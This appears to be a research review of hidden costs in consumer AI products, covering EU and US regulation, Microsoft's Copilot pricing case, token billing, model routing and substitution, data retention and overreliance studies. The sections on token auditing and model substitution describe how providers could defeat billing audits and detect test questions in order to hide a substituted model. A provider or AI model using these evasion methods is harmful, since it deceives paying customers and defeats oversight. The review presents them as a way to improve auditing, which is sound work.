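The European Commission proposed a law on 11 November 2026 that would fill some of these gaps. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every company with an online interface, whatever its business model. The law would cover any AI company that sells to European consumers, and the Commission could fine such a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

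The proposal would also ban ten practices outright, including pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Free trials could not turn into paid plans unless the customer actively agreed.

The proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters particularly for free chatbots, because a regulator could then challenge a design that kept people talking even if they never bought anything. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the definition as a clarification of existing law, but leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents, which can act and buy on a person's behalf. It also seems unclear whether a slanted recommendation inside an answer would count as interface design, though the general ban on misleading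 practices might cover it.

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks (rewards for using an app on consecutive days) and certain interactions with AI. A leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong a conversation, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. That wording would apply to companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, and perhaps to some general assistants.

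Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. Research on defaults supports this objection, since most people would probably not change the setting. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and annoy customers. Of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted people to opt in to these features, but people who answer such consultations may not be typical users.

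None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so if it enters into force in late 2027, as Goodwin thought possible, companies would have to comply from late 2028. A separate proposal on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, also contains rules on "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term had never before appeared in the binding provisions of an EU legislative text.

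### American state laws

State laws in the United States tend to cover narrower groups of products:

| State law | Took effect | Products covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Chatbots that offer something like therapy | Label any ad in a conversation and name the sponsor; don't use what the person writes to choose ads for other products |
| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Chatbots that simulate a lasting personal relationship | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind people every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
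| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs over repeated conversations | Have a procedure for suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |

Only Utah's law deals directly with a conflict of interest between the company and the user, and it covers a small part of the market. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, among others. How courts read its definition may determine whether it covers a general assistant that some people treat as a friend.

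California's privacy law is broader in one way. Under it, agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent, and this applies to businesses above a certain size, including AI companies. But the law protects personal data, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot had steered to an expensive plan. U.S. Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in 2026 that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to Ji and colleagues.

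### Why the cost is harder to measure

Robinhood's customers couldn't see their losses either, but a regulator with the records could calculate them. Each share order has a time, a size and a price, so the regulator can compare that price with what other brokers obtained for similar orders and add up the differences. This is how the SEC could arrive at $34.1 million.

Most chatbot answers have no market price to compare them with. Suppose a cheap model drafts a letter to a landlord and leaves out the tenant's strongest argument, and the tenant doesn't get a $500 deposit back. The tenant may never learn that a better model would have included the argument. Even if they do, nobody can be sure the landlord would have paid.

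The problem is smaller where there is a correct answer. A researcher could give 1,000 programming tasks or questions about drug doses to both the model a company advertises and the one its customers get, then compare the number of errors. That is fairly close to comparing execution prices. This test works much less well for advice about a job or a marriage, and hardly at all for measuring the gradual loss of a skill.

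*EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) gives an official figure of €10.3 billion a year for European consumers' financial losses from unfair digital practices. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the new law could prevent €13.7 billion in damage a year. A law can't prevent more than the total damage, so the two figures must measure different things. The larger one includes the value of lost time, which may explain the gap. Neither figure is specific to AI.

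Chatbots also adapt to each person. Barber and colleagues could test the effect of Robinhood's "Top Movers" list because each stock was either on it or off it. Two people who ask a chatbot to recommend a laptop may get different answers because of what they said earlier, what the company has stored about them, or the randomness models normally use to generate text. One bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence of what other people see.

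Ads could vary in the same way. *Monetizing Intelligence* assumes that each plan comes with a set amount of advertising, which people accept when they choose it. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company that decides whether to show an ad question by question. A free user who is close to subscribing may get an ad-free answer because it can persuade them to pay. This incentive grows as free users cost the company more and weakens as subscribers cost more to serve. An inspector who opened a new account might never see what such a user sees.

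Adaptation also matters legally, because a conversation can reveal that someone is lonely, exhausted or short of money. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that such circumstances make anyone vulnerable to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect them and adjust. The proposed EU law recognizes vulnerability from personal circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair judgment, so someone who is merely tired after work might not qualify.

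### Access, competition and switching

Defenders of simple AI products can reasonably argue that ease of use has given many people help they could not otherwise get. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may benefit even from a mediocre letter. *Monetizing Intelligence* supports part of this argument, since advertising pays for a useful service that some people would otherwise not have.

This makes AI more like Robinhood, since free trading also helped many people with small accounts while some other customers got a worse deal. Wider access is a good reason to allow a product, but it doesn't justify every default or hidden substitution inside it. A fair comparison sets the chatbot against the same chatbot without the questionable design, unless the company couldn't afford to offer that version.

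Competition is a better reason to doubt the comparison. Several large companies sell similar chatbots, and Ji and colleagues note that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Their analysis assumes a monopoly, and a company with close rivals might not be able to make its middle plans worse and charge its best customers more.

Competition led Robinhood's rivals to abolish their commissions, which customers could see, but Robinhood's poor execution of trades continued for more than two and a half years. Competition in AI probably works best for improving speed, price and usage limits and reducing obvious mistakes. It should do less about a conflict of interest that users can't detect. Independent tests of models help, but they may not cover the exact version that free users get when demand is high.

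Switching chatbots is also easier than switching brokers was for Robinhood's customers. Moving shares to another broker can take days, while trying a second chatbot takes a few minutes and is often free. But many people may not bother, just as many participants in the search-engine experiment described earlier never switched back from Bing.

Switching may also become harder as chatbots remember more. OpenAI offered longer memory as an advantage of its Go plan over the free one. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their job, health and family would have to explain it all again to a rival, or accept less personal answers.

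## Which costs do simple AI products keep out of view?

A company can hide a cost by leaving an option off the page. The best-documented example in an AI product so far is Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft showed its Australian customers a new, higher price but, according to the country's competition regulator, didn't tell them they could keep the old one.

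### The plan and its price

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia. It raised the annual price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told existing subscribers in two emails and a blog post, none of which mentioned that each plan had a "Classic" version without Copilot at the old price.

The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it misled about 2.7 million customers into thinking they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. To find the cheaper Classic plan, which didn't include Copilot, they had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. In the ACCC's example, a subscriber gets the first email in January 2025 and the second on 13 April, with about four days left to cancel, and pays A$159 on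 19 April without learning that they could have paid A$109.

The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately left Classic out to get more people onto the more expensive plans. Customers who found Classic while cancelling helped alert the regulator.

Microsoft (2025) apologized in November, saying it "could have been clearer" and that it had added AI in response to demand. It emailed subscribers about Classic and offered to refund the difference in price to eligible customers who switched by the end of the year.

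Microsoft is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of the defence by the law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits that it raised prices and accepts that the emails and the post did not mention Classic. But Microsoft denies that Classic was a third option for everyone. It calls the plan a "retention offer", a temporary product without new AI features for people who had already started to cancel. It also argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that its emails told them how to manage their subscriptions.

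The retention argument makes some commercial sense, since companies don't usually advertise discounts meant for customers who are about to leave. But Classic was an unusual discount, because it gave subscribers the features they already had at the price they were already paying. Microsoft did mention Classic in a blog post and a support article in January 2025, but Robinhood had also disclosed its order-flow payments in places where few customers looked. Maddocks expects Microsoft's main arguments to face "real headwinds", but the court had not ruled when the firm published its analysis on 20 July 2026.

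Two European regulators are looking into the same price change. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, concerned that Microsoft had apparently moved customers to a more expensive plan by default. Britain's regulator, the CMA, followed on 27 July; it has made no finding and expects to give an update by the end of the year (*Microsoft*, 2026).

None of this shows how many people the missing option affected. If one in five of the 2.7 million would have chosen Classic, 540,000 people each paid A$40 or A$50 a year more than they would have, a total of A$22 million to A$27 million. Their loss would be smaller if they got some use out of Copilot, and Microsoft would gain less than the total because running Copilot costs money.

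Microsoft has some evidence on this because it knows how many people switched after the apology. That number could be too high an estimate, since the refund gave people an extra reason to switch, or too low, because staying with Copilot required no action and some people had presumably got used to it.

### Amazon Prime

The American case against Amazon concerns Prime, which offers benefits such as free shipping and has little to do with AI. But it went further than the Australian case has so far. It also relied partly on a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which would cover AI plans that renew automatically.

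The FTC alleged that Amazon used confusing screens to enroll millions of people in Prime without their consent, then made it hard to cancel. One button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Employees wrote in internal documents that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

Before the trial, Judge John Chun found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing information before fully disclosing Prime's terms. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* (2025) reports that Chun left the rest to a jury, including whether Amazon offered a simple way to cancel. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that customers had to confirm three more times after clicking "End Membership".

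Amazon settled in September 2025, three days after jury selection, so the jury never reached a verdict. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds come to about $43 each. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the method they used to sign up. The company said that it had always followed the law and that the settlement only required it to keep its current process (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*, Associated Press).

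Amazon's extra cancellation steps allegedly kept people paying for something they no longer wanted. Microsoft's customers could find the cheaper plan by starting to cancel, so they might have been better off doing that. A regulator that only counted the clicks needed to cancel would probably catch the problem at Amazon but miss the one at Microsoft.

### Paying for text nobody sees

Businesses and programmers often pay for AI by the token. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens too. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer with 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning costs the customer 5 cents, of which half a cent is for the visible answer.

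OpenAI charged users for all of o1 and o3's reasoning but showed them only a short summary of it. It's reasonable for companies to charge for reasoning, because they pay for the computing power and the answer is often better as a result. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons companies have for not showing it: competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might expose private information.

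Even with an honest provider, customers can't easily predict the bill because they don't know how long the model will reason. The problem is worse with coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and typically send the model the whole history at each one. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read 420,000 tokens in total. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which lowers the bill but makes it even harder to predict.

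In June 2025, the coding tool Cursor changed its $20-a-month plan from a fixed number of fast requests to $20 worth of use at the model companies' prices. Some customers used up their allowance after a few requests to an expensive model, and some who hadn't set a spending limit got unexpected charges. In July, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologized for how the company had communicated the change and promised refunds. The company said it changed the plan because newer models could use far more tokens on a difficult request, so requests no longer cost roughly the same. That seems a fair reason to charge by use, but the old plan was much easier to understand.

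### Could a provider overstate the count?

A dishonest provider could also charge for tokens that the model never produced, even when customers see all the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains how. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

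Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, since an unnatural split would then look suspicious. This makes cheating harder, but they built a program that still found plausible splits with more tokens and earned more than it cost to run. They propose charging by the character instead, because "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it. A provider could set the price per character to keep its average profit margin.

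Charging by the character would remove a provider's reason to split words differently, but the provider could still earn more by producing longer answers or overstating the length of hidden reasoning.

Independent auditors can help if they have access to the model. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a trusted auditor needed only about 70 queries to catch a provider that misreported its counts. But Hoque and colleagues found ways around three kinds of audit, including a statistical one for text that customers can see:

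| Audit | What the auditor checks | How a provider could cheat | Overstatement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer | Submit extra copies of the real reasoning | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count is plausible for the question and answer | Supply misleading data when the auditor trains its software | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Whether the counts are consistent over many texts | Overstate some counts and understate others | 51% |

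Under the first result, a customer who owed $100 for reasoning would be billed about $1,569. Rejecting duplicate passages would not prevent overcharging, because a provider could add a few tokens to each copy so that no two were identical and still overstate the token count by 687%.

The auditors in these tests relied on evidence that the provider supplied or could influence. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control, such as hardware that certifies what it has run, or a third party that runs the same request again. They ran their experiments in a laboratory, so the percentages show what a dishonest company could do without being caught, not what any company has done.

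### Making the answer longer

A provider could report every token accurately and still inflate the bill by getting the model to write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open models in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. All five made the average answer more than ten times as long. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average, so a customer checking the answers for correctness would probably not have noticed.

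Chen and colleagues detect from outside whether a provider has told its model to write at length by asking each question twice, the second time with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. If the model is already writing at length, the extra instruction adds less than it normally would. The test flagged providers about 85% of the time, averaged over providers that cheat on anything from none to all of their requests. It wrongly flagged honest set-ups less than 2% of the time.

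The researchers then ran the test on 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They say this doesn't prove that any provider lengthened its answers deliberately. Their results also call for caution because six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold, and none of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. The newer models that the other 11 advertised may simply respond less to the extra instruction. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether they do.

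Customers can set a spending limit, which caps any overspending but doesn't show them whether it happened. People on a flat subscription don't face this problem.

### Who chooses the model?

A router is software that switches between AI models, and ChatGPT has used one since GPT-5. The router estimates how difficult each request is, and the company sets the difficulty at which it will pay for the more expensive model.

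Suppose an AI product handles a million requests a day, and each request costs 0.2 cents on a cheap model or 2 cents on an expensive one. If the router sends 60% of requests to the cheap model, the company pays $9,200 a day. If the company raises the threshold so that 80% go there, it pays $5,600. The user sees the same text box, but the $3,600 daily saving may come with worse answers for the 20% of requests that moved.

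When OpenAI introduced its router, it said that routing depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, whether it needed tools, and instructions such as "think hard about this". It also said that smaller models would take over once people reached their usage limits. Users could learn from this roughly how the router worked, but not how much weight OpenAI gave to its own costs.

OpenAI's reason for the router was that people shouldn't have to study a list of models before asking a question, and some evidence suggests it helped them. A few days after the launch, Sam Altman said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people had apparently never opened the old menu, so automatic choice gave them a more expensive model than they would have picked. A router can save the company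 money on easy questions and still improve the answers to hard ones. Comparing the two models' answers, especially to requests near the threshold, could show whether it does.

### Getting a different model from the one you paid for

A router may give someone a weaker model than they expected, but the company doesn't break a promise if it only offered to choose a model for them. That changes when a customer pays for a named model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for secretly supplying another model while charging for the advertised one. The paper acknowledges that the intent may be harmless, but notes that software built on the service may become less reliable.

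Most of the evidence concerns resellers, called gateways or relays, that offer several companies' models through one account, sometimes at a low price. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) examined ten commercial gateways and found downgraded models and pricing deviations. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of gateways in which bills were off by as much as 62.8%.

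A customer can catch a reseller that uses a substitute model for every answer, and can do so at fairly low cost. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. The auditor picks questions that the official service answers consistently, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently, and puts them to the reseller. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried, across 16 services, and raised no false alarm when it compared a service with itself. Testing a seller of GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive models, cost about 67 cents.

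A company that secretly substitutes a weaker model is much harder to catch if it does so for only some requests. Suppose the real model gets 90% of test questions right, the substitute gets 60%, and the company uses the substitute for one request in ten. The overall score falls from 90% to 87%. With 200 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points, so a score of 87% is weak evidence of substitution. With 2,000 questions, chance typically moves it by only about 0.7 points, so the same score is much stronger evidence.

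Asking more questions doesn't solve everything, because honest companies also run the same model in different ways. For instance, they may use different settings for how random its answers are, which could also produce a small gap. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by looking for answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any level of randomness. When a seller replaced 10% of answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. A flag is enough to justify a closer look at a seller, but a customer who tested 26 honest services could still expect one or two false flags.

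A determined seller could also prepare for the test by recognizing common test questions and sending them to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, imitated the answers that auditors look for. Some websites now rank resellers, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites two, along with a free auditing program. Public rankings help honest sellers stand out, but they also show dishonest sellers which tests to prepare for.

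These studies provide little evidence about the large AI companies' own products. A test that uses the official service as its standard can't detect changes in that service. Apps such as ChatGPT are also harder to test than the services sold to programmers, because stored memories and the company's hidden instructions affect the answers. There is fairly strong evidence that some resellers deliver less than they advertise, but no comparable evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google secretly replace a model that a customer has selected and paid for.

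### What happens to the conversations

Companies can also benefit from what people type. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the privacy policies of six large American AI developers in 2025. All six apparently trained on consumers' conversations by default, and some kept them indefinitely.

The companies say that training on user data improves their products, as GitHub did when it changed Copilot's default. Anthropic, which keeps conversations for up to five years if a user agrees to training, says that models take years to develop and that older conversations help it detect misuse. These reasons are plausible, and other users may benefit as well as the company. But GitHub exempted its business customers from the change, which suggests that customers with lawyers and some bargaining power would rather not contribute their data.

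The text box doesn't show that the decision to allow training on conversations is partly irreversible. If a user turns training off at Anthropic, the company stops training on new conversations, but this doesn't remove old ones from models already trained on them. Because users can change the setting at any time, it seems to offer more protection than it does.

Companies don't fully control how long they keep data. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI objected, but it had to keep preserving new conversations until that September. During those months, pressing "delete" did not erase a conversation as it normally would have.

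The defaults are easy to establish because the companies publish them, but the loss probably varies widely between users. A stored conversation may never harm most people, but someone whose medical history leaked could suffer serious harm.

### The cost of leaving

The memory that makes a chatbot more useful can also keep people from moving to a better one. Suppose a rival chatbot would be worth $3 a month more to someone if it knew as much about them as their current one does. Rebuilding the memory would take four hours, or $60 of their time at $15 an hour. Switching would take 20 months to make up for that, so they might sensibly stay with the worse product. Their current provider could also raise its price by a dollar or two without much risk of losing them. None of this would have appeared on the screen when they first turned memory on, before they had any stored memory to lose by leaving.

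This argument comes from economic theory, and the numbers are hypothetical. People who mostly ask unrelated questions may lose little by switching, and a new chatbot can learn the important facts in a few conversations. It would help to know how many people stay with a chatbot they like less because of what it remembers. Companies could estimate this by offering some users an easy way to transfer the chatbot's memories to another one.

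European law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a form that another company's software can read. But under regulators' guidance, this right does not cover what the company has inferred about them. That may leave out a useful part of a chatbot's memory, such as an inference that someone prefers short answers.

Companies trying to win customers have a reason to make switching easier. In October 2025, Anthropic, which had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, began letting people import memories into Claude from other chatbots and export them. A user could move from ChatGPT by asking it to write out what it remembered and pasting the result into Claude. This takes a few minutes instead of four hours, but it depends on the old chatbot producing a complete list, and few people would remember enough of what they had told it to notice omissions.

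## Does easier AI help lead people to rely on it too much?

An AI product that saves people effort may also lead them to skip the effort of checking its answers. If an answer is wrong, they may take the wrong dose of a medicine, or file a court brief that cites six cases a chatbot made up, as lawyers in New York did in 2023. Over time, they may also lose skills by letting the AI do the work.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

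The overreliance rate is the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user accepts 78 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The overreliance rate is 80% (16 out of 20) and the underreliance rate is 2.5% (2 out of 80).

Now suppose the company adds a confirmation step that makes the user more suspicious of every answer, so they accept 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Overreliance falls to 50%, but underreliance rises to 12.5%. If the user finds the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong one, and gets the question wrong whenever they reject a right one, their score falls from 82 to 80. Researchers who measured only overreliance would count this as a success. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied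 underreliance less, although it can do as much harm.

The number of errors also depends on how good the AI is. If it were right on 98 of the 100 questions, a user with an 80% overreliance rate would accept one or two wrong answers instead of 16. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a better model's mistakes are more convincing and so harder to catch. Even if they are right, a user who accepted every answer would get only two questions wrong. The stronger worry is that people will give a better model harder and more important work.

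A user who agrees with the AI may have known the answer already, so agreement isn't always a sign of reliance. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then record how often they switch to the AI's answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far people move toward the AI's estimate. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 160 has moved 60% of the way. But having to answer first adds friction, which may change the behavior the researchers are trying to measure.

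They also don't suit a long conversation, in which a user might adopt a chatbot's way of framing a problem but reject its conclusion. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers instead planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's replies, gave participants a search engine to check them, and looked for those statements in the work participants handed in.

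Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome when there is no agreed right answer, as with relationship advice. They would count someone as overrelying if they follow the AI and don't get the result they wanted. A drawback is that following sensible advice and then having bad luck would count as overreliance. They also accept that little evidence exists on how common overreliance is outside experiments, which they blame partly on poor measures. The lack of evidence is a good reason to develop better measures, but it doesn't show that overreliance is widespread.

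### What the interface changes

A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, while a search engine gives a list of results. *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those using the AI tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low. In another study, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when they were often wrong, and several trusted the chatbot over a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Both studies compared whole tools, so they can't separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of seeing only one answer.

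Most chatbot answers also give no sign of how likely they are to be wrong. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which raters often preferred confident answers, correct or not. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce reliance, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

Adding information to an AI's answer doesn't always help. In the research that *Is That Clear?* reviews, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about academic research. People trusted the AI less when they used this interface, but the extra effort it required may have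 left them with less attention for editing their own text.

Chatbots also offer help that people haven't asked for. The blog post *ChatGPTs 'Helpful' Suggestions Are Actually a Design Problem* discusses a student who asks for a summary of a document and then for an essay outline. The chatbot supplies the outline and offers to draft the opening paragraphs, so the student has to turn down help to keep doing the writing. The post calls these offers a default that designers chose and could change. It doesn't measure how many students accept them, but the research on defaults suggests many would.

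Accepting an AI's work can take a single click or keystroke, while checking it may take several minutes. Renée Gosline, a researcher at MIT, ran a test with people who were using AI to create content. Some got their results instantly, while others faced a short delay or a prompt to review the output. Gosline says in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* that the delay or prompt led people to catch more errors without adding much time to the task.

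### Making people stop and think

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such interruptions in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. One made people choose an answer before seeing the AI's. The interruptions reduced overreliance compared with an interface that only explained the AI's advice, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the people who benefited most were those already inclined to think hard about problems. If that holds generally, such interruptions may do the least for the people most likely to accept answers unchecked.

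Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a milder approach in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. They asked 100 Americans multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and gave them a button that revealed an AI's answer. About half the participants had to confirm with a second button that they wanted to see the answer, but only on topics where they had beaten the AI in a warm-up quiz. The second button came with a note comparing their accuracy with the AI's.

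The AI was an old model that the researchers had weakened further on two topics. It was right about 30% of the time in foreign policy and mathematics, 60% in computer science and 90% in biology.

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the other group's. They got 46% of the foreign policy questions right, compared with 40% in the other group, and 66% of the mathematics questions, compared with 67%.

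Unexpectedly, people in the friction group asked for the AI's help less often even in biology, where nobody saw the second button because nobody had beaten the AI on that topic in the warm-up. The notes on other topics may have made them think the AI was bad at everything. Both groups got 67% of the biology questions right, while copying the AI every time would have scored about 90%, so people's main mistake on that topic was relying on the AI too little.

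The experiment can't show what the extra click did by itself, because the click always came with the note. Some participants said they were put off by being told the AI would mostly get the answer wrong.

Newer AI products often show a plan of the steps they will take, which gives users another chance to catch a mistake. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to consider how changing a step would affect the result. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

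People asked to look for assumptions overrelied on AI less than people asked to consider alternatives, but neither group differed significantly from the one that got no questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the type of question matters than that asking questions helps. Participants found the question about alternatives more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback might pick the less effective design.

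Making people wait for help can also do harm. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students material to study for a test, with a cash incentive to do well. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading on their own for a while. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unlimited access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

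One possible reason is that students with unlimited access could ask for help as soon as they got stuck. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog post about the experiment, they asked shorter questions and gradually made the tutor part of their studying. This is compatible with the finding that answering first reduces overreliance, because the two experiments measured different things. People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, but making them keep reading a confusing page may just leave them confused.

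### What happens when the AI is gone

An AI can help people get more answers right while they use it and still leave them less able to work without it. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to test people without the AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026), reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct result at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

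That gap is probably overstated. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the analysis kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% compared with 77%) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipped problems was not. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse after losing access to the AI.

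How people used the AI in the second experiment seems to have mattered:

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| Not using it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, which had no AI. Being offered an AI and not using it is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had scored similarly on the easy test. Differences in ability or motivation may also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

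The results also don't show that people lost a skill they already had. People in the control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so the AI group may have learned less. Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, which gave them little reason to persist. Still, an effect that appears after about 15 minutes could matter a lot for someone who uses AI every day to avoid practice. Much longer studies would be needed to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears.

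Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss among high school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4. Grace Liu and colleagues note that a version of the AI that guided students towards the answer partly prevented this loss. Because the researchers assigned students to the versions, the study is better evidence that the form of help matters than a comparison of people who chose their own version would be.

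### AI tutors in real classrooms

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had learned.

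Pupils in these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a mathematics test, about the difference between the 50th and the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside organization wrote and ran the test, a useful safeguard when a company is evaluating its own product. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more than those who were struggling.

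*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (October 2026), reports a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. When sections of the same course were compared, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was also 0.90 standard deviations lower.

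In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% contained direct solutions. The Maryland assistant, by contrast, answered directly by default. It had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

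Low use of the Maryland assistant weakens the case that guiding questions help students and direct answers harm them. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once. He argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't believable.

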